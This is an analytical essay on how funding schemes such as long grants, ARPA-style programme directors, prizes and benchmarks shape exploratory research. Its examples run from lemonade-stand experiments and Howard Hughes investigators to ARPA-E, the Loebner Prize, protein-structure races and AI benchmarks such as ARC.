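Perhaps people who earned nothing in the early rounds took this as a hint to explore. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed another group both schemes and had each person roll a die to determine which one they got. Of those who got the late reward, 69 per cent finished at the school, compared with 39 per cent of those who got a share of all profits.

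A second experiment followed Manso's model more closely. In each of two periods, thirty people could stay at home, mine a mountain that yielded gold half the time, or mine another that was either always rich or always empty. When the second mountain had a 35 per cent chance of being rich, 24 people tried it first if they were paid only for the second period, but only nine did if they were paid for both. When the chance was 5 per cent, 17 people stayed at home in the first period if they were paid only for the second, and the funder would have made more money by paying for both. Tolerating failure is therefore wasteful when the untried method is unlikely enough to succeed.

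These experiments are good evidence that pay can change how much people explore. But the lemonade sellers learned their exact profit after every round, and the school was there for them to find. People working on a vague problem have neither advantage. The AEA RCT Registry's *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* describes an attempt by researchers in China and Singapore to repeat the lemonade experiment. The study is due to end in April 2026 but is listed as ongoing.

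### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence from real research comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with scientists on standard NIH grants. The institute urges its investigators to take risks, and if it ends an appointment, it keeps paying them for two more years, much as Ederer and Manso paid people whose games ended early. A standard NIH grant has more specific aims and stops at once if the agency doesn't renew it.

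The institute appoints people who are already distinguished, so most NIH grantees would have made a poor comparison. In 2009, when the study was still a working paper, MIT News reported that it followed the work of 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 until 2006. It compared them with one group of 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and another of 92 scientists with MERIT grants, which the NIH awards to highly promising projects.

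Azoulay and colleagues used propensity-score weighting to make the groups more alike. This means estimating from each scientist's record how likely she was to receive an appointment, and giving more weight to the unappointed scientists who most resembled the appointed ones. They also compared changes over time. If $H$ is the average output of the Howard Hughes investigators and $N$ that of the weighted comparison group, the estimated effect is

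$$(H_{\text{after}}-H_{\text{before}})-(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}})$$

This removes any difference between the groups that is constant over time. For example, if Howard Hughes investigators had always published two more major papers a year than the others, that gap would cancel out.

According to the 2009 figures, the Howard Hughes investigators had twice as many papers in the most-cited 5 per cent of their fields as the early prizewinners, and three times as many in the top 1 per cent. They had about as many in the top 5 per cent as the MERIT grantees, but 50 per cent more in the top 1 per cent. According to the published version, the investigators also produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate.

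Franzoni and Veugelers point out that the investigators had more flops as well as more hits than the early prizewinners. Manso's theory predicts this, since people who explore should fail more often. The investigators also seem to have changed direction. The keywords they introduced into their own work were about 10 per cent more varied than the prizewinners', and a wider range of journals cited their papers.

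It is much less clear that tolerance was the reason. Adventurous scientists might produce more hits and more flops whoever funded them. A vice president of the institute told MIT News that it had "identified highly creative scientists" and given them freedom, so the institute itself attributes its success partly to whom it chose. The gap was also much smaller in the comparison with MERIT grantees, which suggests that part of the difference from the early prizewinners came from who the investigators were. Comparing changes over time doesn't entirely solve this problem, because the institute may be good at spotting people whose work is about to take off.

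An appointment also brings generous funding, and a laboratory with more money can run more experiments and so have more hits and more flops. Howard Hughes investigators are also free to change topic. A funder could allow that and still dismiss people after one bad year, or tolerate failure but hold people to the original plan. Because the investigators get both kinds of leniency, the comparison can't separate their effects.

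Prestige might matter too, if people cite a paper because its author has a famous appointment. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tested this with papers that Howard Hughes investigators had published before they were appointed. The money couldn't have improved those papers, so any extra citations after the appointment had to come from a change in how other scientists saw them. They paired each paper with a very similar one by an unsuccessful contender for an appointment. The appointment increased citations only slightly and for a short time.

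Prestige of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain a doubling of major papers. But the increase was larger for papers in novel areas and for papers that combined several fields, so citations may make the exploratory work that long grants are supposed to encourage look better than it is. The test was also designed to exclude the other benefits of prestige, such as attracting better students.

The Howard Hughes study is fairly good evidence that carefully chosen biologists do excellent work when they get everything the institute offers, but weaker evidence that another funder could get similar results just by making its grants longer. Pierre Azoulay told MIT News that the study was "the first word on the topic, not the last" and did not conclude that the NIH should become a version of the institute.

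### Telling good failures from bad ones

A funder who tolerates failure also protects people who work badly or hardly work at all. Suppose a researcher who makes no effort has a 90 per cent chance of failing in the first period, compared with 69 per cent for one who honestly tries the new method. One failure is then only weak evidence of which kind of researcher the funder is paying.

Defenders of long grants can reply that they would tolerate failure only for a limited time. The honest researcher returns to the known method after her failure, so her chance of failing in all five remaining periods is 3 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the idle researcher. A strict review after six periods would therefore be much more accurate than one after a single period.

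This works less well for vague problems, because there may be no known method to go back to. If every available approach has a 5 per cent chance of working, a researcher who tries six of them has a 74 per cent chance of failing every time. If they all fail, her record will look like that of somebody who did nothing. A researcher can also work hard on something hopeless. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that many risky or novel proposals have no significant potential to produce a breakthrough, so a funder who rewards risk for its own sake will pay for a lot of bad ideas.

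The funder could look at the work as well as the result. Manso notes that a funder with even an imperfect indication of what the researcher did should base part of her pay on it. A chemist can often tell whether a colleague's failed experiment was well designed and whether it ruled anything out. Experts on a vague problem may be able to make the same judgments even if they disagree about what would solve it, though they may also approve of careful work on the wrong question.

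Another reply is that some people don't need to be watched. In the lemonade experiment, participants on a fixed wage tended to record either all their choices or none, so some kept full records even though nobody was paying them for good results. A funder who could identify such conscientious people in advance would need incentives less. But the case for long grants then depends heavily on choosing the right people, and few funders can be as selective as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

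How much idleness a funder should accept depends on what the successes are worth. If all successes are worth the same, exploring for six periods gains only 0.03 successes per researcher, and the funder would lose that gain if more than about one researcher in eighty used the secure funding to do nothing. But advocates of long grants believe successes from new methods are sometimes worth far more than ordinary ones. If each such success were worth ten times as much, the funder would do better with long grants even if four in five researchers did nothing.

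## The case for programme directors who define the problem

In an ARPA-style programme, the director decides what the problem is, whereas a long grant leaves that to the researcher. Advocates of such programmes think many vague problems stay vague because nobody has both the time and the authority to clarify them. A director has both, and can pay several teams to pursue the same sub-goals by different methods.

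The US Department of Defense created the agency now called DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises. By 2018 DARPA had about 100 programme directors and spent about $3 billion a year. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research: Promises and Challenges of the “ARPA Model”*, identify four features that DARPA shares with ARPA-E, its counterpart for energy. Both agencies can hire people and sign contracts quickly, and their directors design their own programmes, choose projects at their own discretion and manage them closely. The four features probably work best together, because a director who takes chances on controversial projects needs the power to stop the bad ones, but nobody had tested this by 2019.

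### How a programme runs

An ARPA-E director typically serves for three years and may spend half that time designing a programme. She talks to researchers and companies, holds workshops, and looks for promising work that other funders have neglected. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that, according to several former directors, the worst response when they presented an idea to colleagues was for nobody to challenge it.

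One early programme, BEEST, aimed to make electric cars affordable. In 2010, ARPA-E asked for proposals for batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when they usually cost $800 to $1,200. It did not specify how to make them. ARPA-E selected nine of the 74 full proposals, and the programme's projects included new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. Funding different methods deals with a weakness of prizes, where all the entrants may try the same one.

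Applicants usually start with a short concept paper. Up to 2015, ARPA-E encouraged about 19 per cent of them to write a full proposal and selected 24 per cent of the full proposals it received. Outside experts score each proposal, and the applicants reply to the criticisms. The director then recommends which to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. The agency and the researchers then negotiate a budget and milestones. Researchers report every quarter, and agency staff visit their laboratories. A director can give a project more time or money, rewrite its milestones, or end it.

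George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, expected anyone proposing a programme to answer a list of questions, which the agency still uses:

1. What are you trying to do? (Explain it without jargon.)
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
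6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the midterm and final exams?

Answering the last question requires a specification. Somebody proposing to make AI systems reliably honest could explain the aim and the risks in plain English but have no final exam to offer. She might still be able to suggest a midterm exam, and a director can write a better one the following year. A prize funder can't easily change the target once teams have spent their own money pursuing it.

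### What it is worth to stop a project early

Suppose a director has $30 million, and each project costs $1 million a year for three years and has a 10 per cent chance of success. She can pay for ten projects, which give her a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, the same as the ten teams competing for a prize. If she reviews the projects after a year and stops half of those that would fail and none that would succeed, the average cost per project falls to $2.1 million. She can then start 14 projects, which raises her chance of at least one success to 77 per cent.

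More generally, let $p$ be a project's chance of success, $d$ the share of failures that she stops, and $e$ the share of future successes that she stops by mistake. With a budget of $B$ million dollars, the number of projects she can start is

$$N=\frac{B}{1+2\left[p(1-e)+(1-p)(1-d)\right]}$$

and her chance of at least one success is $1-[1-p(1-e)]^N$. If the milestones tell her nothing and she stops half of the projects at random, she can start 15, but her chance of a success falls to 54 per cent. She would have done better not to review them at all. Even if she still catches half of the failures, the review does more harm than good once she mistakenly stops more than about three in ten of the projects that would have succeeded. Active management therefore depends on having milestones that are related to the goal, which is the difficulty with a vague problem.

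This model also seems to conflict with Manso's argument that people explore only when they can fail safely. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues reply that the director does much of the exploring by choosing an untried area and backing uncertain projects, and that the agency tolerates her failures. This is reasonable if the director knows which untried methods are worth funding. But researchers who could lose their funding after missing a milestone still have a reason to propose milestones they know they can meet.

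### Connecting people who don't talk to each other

Directors can also change a field by introducing people to each other. In *ARPA*, Fuchs summarises her 2010 research on DARPA, for which she interviewed its programme directors. She describes a good director as someone who receives other people's ideas and needs enough vision to see which ideas belong together.

One director told her how he came to fund work on silicon-germanium, a material for computer chips. Jason Woo of UCLA showed him a graph of how one of the material's electrical properties changed with the amount of germanium, but the graph had only two points. The director said two dots didn't make a programme and asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and received a small grant. The director then phoned someone at IBM, who said the company had been looking at the same effect. He gave IBM about $2 million.

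DARPA's directors also hold workshops where the teams have to present their work to each other, and they sometimes make rival technologies compete. One director made every team use a process compatible with ordinary silicon chips, because he didn't want anyone to get the world's best results with a method the rest of the industry couldn't use. Neither a prize nor a long grant provides this kind of coordination.

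There is some evidence that the introductions lead to new collaborations. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues cite a study by Colatat, which found that MIT researchers with DARPA money were more likely to form them than those with money from other agencies. But DARPA may have chosen researchers who liked working with new people. The interviews are harder to interpret, because directors are more likely to remember the phone calls that produced results. A director who organises a field around a bad idea may also do more damage than a committee that funds one bad proposal.

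### Which vague problems are suitable

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues expect the model to suit research with a practical mission, on a young technology, in an industry where it is hard to bring good ideas to market. They don't claim that it works everywhere.

A young technology, in this sense, is one near the start of an S-curve, a graph of performance against research effort. Progress is slow at first, speeds up as people learn what works, and slows again as the technology approaches its limits. The model suits technologies that exist but that few people have tried to improve. Energy meets the third condition because new firms need a lot of capital and have to compete with established suppliers as soon as they start selling. In the drug industry, by contrast, a small firm can take a drug through early trials and then sell itself to a larger one.

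The mission must also have measurable sub-goals. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues doubt that the model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme that aims to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because nobody has a practical measure of that understanding. They also exclude basic research whose sub-goals are hard to define.

This rules out many of the problems where a funder might most want a director's help. In the vague problems that remain, as in Simon's example of an architect designing a house, the whole is unclear but an expert can find clear parts within a year or two. Making electric cars affordable was such a problem, because everyone could see that batteries were too heavy and expensive. A director could also divide the study of the brain into measurable parts, such as how many neurons a new instrument can record at once, but she couldn't be sure that success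 on the parts would lead to an understanding of the whole. The same doubt applies to AI safety, where Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has tried this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme.

### What ARPA-E's directors chose

ARPA-E is unusually easy to study because its directors ask for outside reviews but don't have to follow them. The National Academies' committee found that selected proposals averaged 3.7 out of 5 and the rest 3.3. It considered the directors' independence important but warned that this would not guarantee success, and that the agency was too young for anyone to judge its long-term results.

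Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, each with about three reviews. If the agency had funded the proposals with the highest average scores in each programme, 55 per cent of 165 completed projects would not have been funded. That figure would have been closer to 69 per cent if the directors had ignored the scores completely, so they mostly used the reviews without strictly following them.

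When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney's estimate implies that a proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 2 was about 24 percentage points more likely to win than one with scores of 4, 4 and 4. This result was no longer statistically significant when they left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. A more robust finding was that a high score from at least one reviewer helped a proposal, while a low score from another did little harm. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even after allowing for the scores.

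The projects with low scores did about as well as the others. Overall, 45 per cent of projects led to a publication, 42 per cent to a patent application, and 32 per cent to some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. Low average scores made no significant difference to any of these. Projects that had received one very low score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, but with 15 comparisons, one or two such results could easily occur by chance.

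The directors' choices may still have had a downside. The sample is so small that projects with low average scores could have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to produce a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't observe the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected, which might have done better than anything the agency funded. The study does show that directors will use their freedom to back ideas that a vote would have excluded.

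### What happened to the projects and the firms

*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), a separate study of active management, found that directors often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose time or budget had been cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut. This suggests that the directors were cutting the right projects, although the cuts themselves might have disrupted the work. Even if the directors chose well, their success may not carry over to vague problems, where milestones are harder to judge than they are for a battery.

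*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with other young American clean-technology firms. One group of these firms had applied to ARPA-E and narrowly missed out, and another had money from a more conventional office of the Department of Energy. The table compares each group with firms that had neither applied to ARPA-E nor received money from that office, matched by age, type of technology and whether they already had patents or venture capital.

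| Start-ups | Patents filed, 2011–2014 | Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded by ARPA-E | 2.2 times as many | 1.9 times as much, but not statistically significant |
| Rejected by ARPA-E | 0.6 times as many, not significant | 0.1 times as much |
| Funded by the conventional office | 0.8 times as many, not significant | 1.8 times as much |

The evidence that funded firms produced more patents than similar firms is fairly convincing, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times as many. But directors may have picked firms that were about to invent more anyway, or just encouraged the firms they funded to file patents, which the agency likes to publicise. The funded firms were no more likely than similar ones to survive, or to be bought or listed on a stock exchange.

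The rejected firms did much worse than firms that had never applied. Perhaps ARPA-E attracts firms with risky plans and its money helps them catch up. The directors may also have been good at spotting weak firms, which would be useful in itself. Goldstein and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, the agency complained that the study had left out start-ups that grew from university research it had sponsored.

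Much of this evidence comes from a small group of people. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the National Academies' committee, and Goldstein and Kearney were its consultants. Kearney also invests for a firm that supports some companies that have ARPA-E funding. They disclose all this and are careful about their conclusions, but a study by outsiders would be valuable.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

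In 1983 DARPA began a ten-year effort to produce intelligent machines, partly because Japan had announced a similar project. The agency spent about $1 billion and turned the aim into three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a system to help the navy manage battles.

DARPA planned the work as a pyramid. New chips and faster computers at the bottom would support programs for vision, speech and reasoning, which would make the three applications possible. The plan gave a very vague aim parts, dates and demonstrations, as advocates of programme directors recommend.

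The initiative produced useful advances in computing but not machine intelligence. The vehicle could follow roads slowly in good conditions, and DARPA ended that project in the late 1980s. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman concluded that the vision of intelligent machines gave the research a common purpose but didn't solve the problem of coordinating it. The layers of the pyramid advanced at different speeds. Teams working on the applications needed computers and software that other teams hadn't finished, so they used what they could get, and the parts were never combined as planned. New managers also had different priorities, and later in the decade the agency cut its spending on artificial intelligence and put more emphasis on fast computers.

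DARPA had set dates for inventions that nobody yet knew how to make. No vehicle finished the agency's desert race until 2005, more than twenty years after the initiative began. Arguably, the agency was right to stop the vehicle project when it did, and some of the research proved useful later. But the ability to stop a project only limited the losses from a bad plan and didn't give the directors a better one.

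### Hindsight, judgement and early targets

Admirers of DARPA usually cite the internet and satellite navigation. These are impressive, but people remember them because they worked, and outsiders have rarely been able to study the agency's internal records. Agencies modelled on DARPA have fewer successes to cite. In his foreword to *Visions of ARPA*, a collection edited by Mansfield and Owen, William Schneider calls attempts to copy DARPA "unblemished by success" and suspects that the Department of Energy's other laboratories could have matched ARPA-E with similar funding.

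Advocates reply that one great success can justify many failures. Mansfield and Owen even argue that an agency is too cautious if more than half of its projects fully succeed. They may be right, but an agency could use this argument to excuse almost any record, because a great success might always come later. Buck (2022) offers a better response in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, proposing that new agencies deliberately vary how they work to find out what makes a difference. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues suggest varying the length of directors' terms, the frequency of reviews and the size of budgets.

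A second worry is that a programme depends so much on one person. A director usually leaves before anyone knows whether her programme succeeded, so she has little reason to play safe to protect her record. This lets a good director be bold, but it also means a careless one can avoid the consequences of her mistakes. Criticism from colleagues should catch some mistakes, and directors who want a prominent job afterwards will care what their field thinks of them. A large agency also has some protection because its directors can be wrong in different ways, whereas a funder with a single programme relies on one person's judgement.

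Targets can also become fixed too early. In 2010 another ARPA-E programme, GRIDS, would fund only storage technologies that might eventually cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, and Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues report that this figure became the industry's usual benchmark. A shared benchmark helps if the number is right, but on a vague problem a field could spend years pursuing a number that one person chose before anyone understood the question. The standard reply is that directors can revise their targets, and ARPA-E's directors do revise the milestones, budgets and timelines of individual projects. This is weaker evidence that they would abandon a whole programme's target, and a director who has spent eighteen months choosing one has only eighteen more to discover that it was wrong.

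## The case that rewards pull research towards what can be measured

Programme directors who set targets and funders who announce prizes both have to choose something they can measure. Sceptics of both think this choice can do more harm than the money does good. Researchers who want the reward will work on whatever the measure covers, and when the problem is vague, the measure may leave out most of what the funder wanted.

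The standard economic model of this effect is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper begins with a dispute about whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested, and preferred a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be best even when a good, objective measure is available and people respond strongly to money.

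### Ten units of effort

Suppose a researcher has ten units of effort to divide between work the funder can measure, $m$, and work it can't, $u$. On the honesty problem, $m$ might be spent raising a model's score on questions with known answers, and $u$ on finding out whether a high-scoring model would also be honest about questions nobody can check.

How much a bonus for measured work harms research depends on how measured and unmeasured work combine. If each is worth little without the other, the value of the research might be $\sqrt{mu}$, where $m$ and $u$ are the units of measured and unmeasured work. With ten units in total, an even split gives a value of 5. A bonus that shifts the split to 8 measured and 2 unmeasured reduces the value to 4, and one that shifts all ten units to measured work reduces it to zero, even though the measured work has doubled.

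| Measured and unmeasured effort | Both matter equally, $\sqrt{mu}$ | Measured work matters much more, $m^{0.9}u^{0.1}$ | Either can replace the other, $(m+u)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 and 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A bonus can also make people work harder. When measured and unmeasured work matter equally, a researcher who splits her effort 8 to 2 needs 12.5 units of it to produce as much value as she did with ten units split evenly. So a bonus makes sense if the measure covers most of what matters, or if researchers would otherwise do much less work.

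In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the funder pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured result. In the main version, effort costs the researcher the same whichever task she spends it on. If $a_m$ and $a_u$ are the bonuses per unit of effort and $C$ is the cost of effort to her, she chooses $m$ and $u$ to maximise

$$a_m m + a_u u - C(m+u)$$

The researcher will do both kinds of work only if the bonus for measurable work, $a_m$, equals the bonus for unmeasurable work, $a_u$. Funders can't pay a bonus for work that nobody can measure, so $a_u$ is zero, and even a tiny bonus for measurable work will attract all her effort. Without any bonus, she doesn't mind how she divides her time and may as well do what the funder wants. Most researchers care about the problem as well as the money, so a split of 8 and 2 between measurable and unmeasurable work is more realistic than 10 and 0.

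The case for a fixed salary depends on people working without a bonus. Many scientists seem to do so, though people on a fixed wage in Ederer and Manso's lemonade experiment took less care than the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. A factory can pay one worker for each item she makes and pay another a salary to look after the machines. A research funder could reward one team for its scores and pay another to study whether the scores mean anything. This would help, but the person running the experiments is often the first to notice that they measure the wrong thing, and being rewarded for scores gives her a reason not to say so.

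### The Loebner Prize

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a computer, on any subject, and tries to tell which is which. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass and a smaller prize every year for the most human-like program. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in 1991.

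The prize committee knew that no program could pass the real test, so it made the test easier. Each conversation had to stay on one topic, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Ten judges talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The judges then ranked all eight from least to most human and marked where they thought the humans began.

Joseph Weintraub won $1,500 with a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It often repeated the judges' own words with the pronouns changed, as the program ELIZA had in 1965. When it talked nonsense, a judge could take this for whimsy. Five of the ten judges classified it as human, and three mistook a woman who knew a lot about Shakespeare for a computer. The two humans still had better average rankings than any program. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist and one of the referees, asked Weintraub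 how he would have exposed his own program. Both of Weintraub's suggestions broke the rule against trickery.

Shieber argued that a technology prize is useful only if its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond what people can already do. The Kremer Prize for human-powered flight met both conditions. When Henry Kremer established it in 1959, engineers understood the relevant science but nobody was building such aircraft, and a team won it in 1977. Shieber compared Loebner's contest to an imaginary prize in 1492 for the highest human-powered flight, which must have a winner every year. Somebody wins with springs on his shoes, and because a year is too short to invent the wing, everyone else builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the organisers conclude that nobody has made any progress. Only three programs entered Loebner's contest in 1992, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy.

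Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that a guaranteed prize every year gave people time to pursue long-term goals, and that poor early winners would encourage others to enter. He added that better springs would have been useful in themselves, giving the example of Mozart, who complained about the pain of his coach journey to Vienna in 1781. A funder could defend almost any project this way, since research often has unexpected benefits. The argument about long-term goals is weak because a team working on the wing would win nothing as long as springs went higher, possibly for centuries.

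The organisers later let judges talk about anything, but programs could still use a character to excuse odd answers. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island.

The contest probably didn't divert much research, since almost all the early entrants were amateurs and specialists mostly stayed away. It is better evidence that a bad test rewards the wrong work than that money draws a whole field into such work. Shieber wanted Loebner to fund an occasional award for discoveries that experts thought would eventually help, so that their judgement would replace the test.

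### Racing to publish protein structures

The evidence is stronger for professional scientists in structural biology, where the reward is credit for publishing first. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses this archive to study whether competition leads to worse work.

The archive's software checks how well each structure was made, which is a more direct measure of quality than citation counts. Hill and Stein combined three of its measures: how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the proposed structure fits data that the researchers set aside, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles. They defined a race as two teams working on nearly identical proteins, where the second team had deposited its structure before the archive released the first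 team's. This narrow definition leaves out rivals who gave up early. Researchers also often can't tell whether they have a rival.

Hill and Stein therefore also estimated which proteins were most worth racing for. They used facts known beforehand, such as the organism a protein came from and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were in races about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those at the 10th. Researchers finished the structures of the more promising proteins more than two months faster, against an average of about 21 months, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

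Adjusting for protein size, to allow for the possibility that important proteins are just harder to work on, made little difference to the results. Among projects with the same lead investigator, the estimates imply a quality gap of about half a standard deviation, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. This makes it less certain that haste explains the gap, although the archive doesn't record how long researchers spend growing crystals, and they could cut corners there too.

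Two other findings support the explanation that competition lowered quality. Some government-funded groups try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four fifths for other researchers. Promising proteins should be just as hard for these groups to work on, but the drop in quality was smaller for them. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several fields, in which scientists who expected more competition reported working faster and doing fewer checks.

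Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by doing a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that, at $120,000 per structure, these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Racing does get important structures to other scientists sooner, but the result is fairly worrying for prizes that go to whoever finishes first. Structural biologists could measure quality very well, and it still suffered when the reward depended on something else. On a vague problem, later teams may have no software to show them which results they need to redo.

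### A shared test for speech recognition

The best reply to the sceptics is that AI researchers had decades of freedom from measurement and didn't make good use of it. Koch and Peterson tell this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), using archives and interviews with 45 people. From the 1960s, DARPA gave a few elite groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. The groups disagreed about what intelligence was and demonstrated their theories on toy problems, such as moving virtual blocks. Nobody had a way to settle who was right. DARPA's managers judged progress partly by whether the speakers looked nervous, and grant holders avoided embarrassing each other in front of them.

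In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme director at DARPA, proposed a speech recognition competition. Every team would transcribe the same recordings, which none of them had heard, and the team that got the most words right would get the grant. All teams had to share their methods.

The first competition, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's system used rules written by researchers. BBN Technologies, an engineering firm, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from examples which words are most likely to have produced a series of sounds. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's system won narrowly. Five more teams were invited the following year, and the statistical method decisively beat the rule-based approach.

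Counting correct words settled an argument that years of discussion had not, though it is a crude measure that ignores meaning and gives trivial words the same weight as important ones. All the teams took the same test and shared their methods, so researchers could compare results directly and build on the best method so far. Shared tests, now usually called benchmarks, soon spread to other parts of AI.

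Shieber was unimpressed by the Message Understanding Conferences, a similar series of DARPA tests in which systems had to process written language. He complained that entrants were giving up sophisticated methods for tricks such as spotting keywords. He may have been right about those tricks, but the linguists had also been confident, wrongly, that hidden Markov models were a dead end. Experts can't always tell a trick from a real advance, and measuring results may correct their mistakes.

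Benchmarks have also worked in machine learning despite practices that should have ruined them. Statisticians recommend keeping test data secret, because people who see it can adjust their methods to fit it. Machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over small improvements for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* therefore calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

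It is hard to know how much the tests contributed. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but they needed faster computers and more digital data than researchers had then. DARPA had also picked a task with a clear goal and set aside the question of what intelligence was. A sceptic could say DARPA made progress by abandoning the vague problem. Koch and Peterson think this is too pessimistic, because decades of work on narrow commercial tasks brought the field closer to general AI than free exploration had.

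### How AI research narrowed

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks made AI research less varied. They examined 90,000 papers from 14 major conferences between 1993 and 2018 and estimated how quickly researchers published on five approaches. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, grew very quickly from 2013. The number of papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field shrank.

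The turning point was a 2012 competition to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. A neural network called AlexNet won easily. Its design was very similar to one from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Researchers learned that they could raise their scores by making networks and datasets bigger.

If conference reviewers mainly want papers that report the best score so far, the safest plan for a young researcher is to make a small improvement to the leading method. Machine-learning papers used to include graphs of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that needed little data. Tables of final scores have largely replaced those graphs. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that large networks are hard to understand, so reviewers have less to judge them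 by besides their scores.

But researchers had competed on benchmarks for 25 years before 2012 while several approaches flourished. Koch and Peterson say this was because reviewers still cared about theory and efficiency, and no method was far ahead on the computers of the time. Then graphics chips and large datasets helped neural networks more than their rivals, and technology companies had the money to exploit this. Benchmarks were therefore only one cause, and perhaps not the main one.

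A field can also converge on one approach because it is better. When critics complained that deep learning had no theory, Yann LeCun, one of its pioneers, replied that preferring methods because they have a theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light. The reply is good because it applies the sceptics' own complaint to theory. Koch and Peterson accept that nobody can say whether the narrower field produces knowledge better or worse than a more varied one would have. However, people could follow the reasoning of some of the methods that lost ground, and more methods like that would be useful to anyone trying to check whether an AI system is honest.

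### The ARC Prize

François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Koch and Peterson interviewed, expected the field to explore new directions once bigger networks stopped improving results. In 2019 he had published ARC, a test meant to reward something other than network size. Its puzzles are made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of how one grid turns into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles helps less than it would on most tests. The score stands in for general intelligence, which Chollet understands as the ability to learn new skills efficiently.

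In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million. The grand prize was for the first team to solve 85 per cent of a hidden set of puzzles with limited computing power and publish its method. Nobody won it that year, but the organisers reported that the best score on the hidden puzzles rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent. The team with the highest score chose not to publish its method, so first place went to another team.

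The organisers also gave awards for papers, regardless of score. Several in 2024 developed test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself to a puzzle's examples before answering. In 2025, the best team solved 24 per cent of a harder set called ARC-AGI-2. The top paper award that year went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a tiny network that repeatedly revises its own answer. Benchmarks are said to discourage this kind of work. The limit on computing power probably encouraged it, because entrants couldn't win just by building a bigger model.

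The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. The player must work out the rules of an unfamiliar interactive environment. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's published results, people can solve every environment, while the best AI model at launch scored about 0.5 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 is only a stand-in for general intelligence, so a model could score well on it without being generally intelligent. It is also unclear how much the prize contributes to progress on the test, since AI companies have many other reasons to improve their models.

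### When a proxy helps

A team that transcribed more words correctly from recordings it had never heard had almost certainly built a better transcriber, whereas a team in Loebner's contest could do better just by choosing a clever topic. Before announcing a prize, a funder could pay a few people to look for the easiest way to win it. The test needs more work if they can win without doing anything the funder wants.

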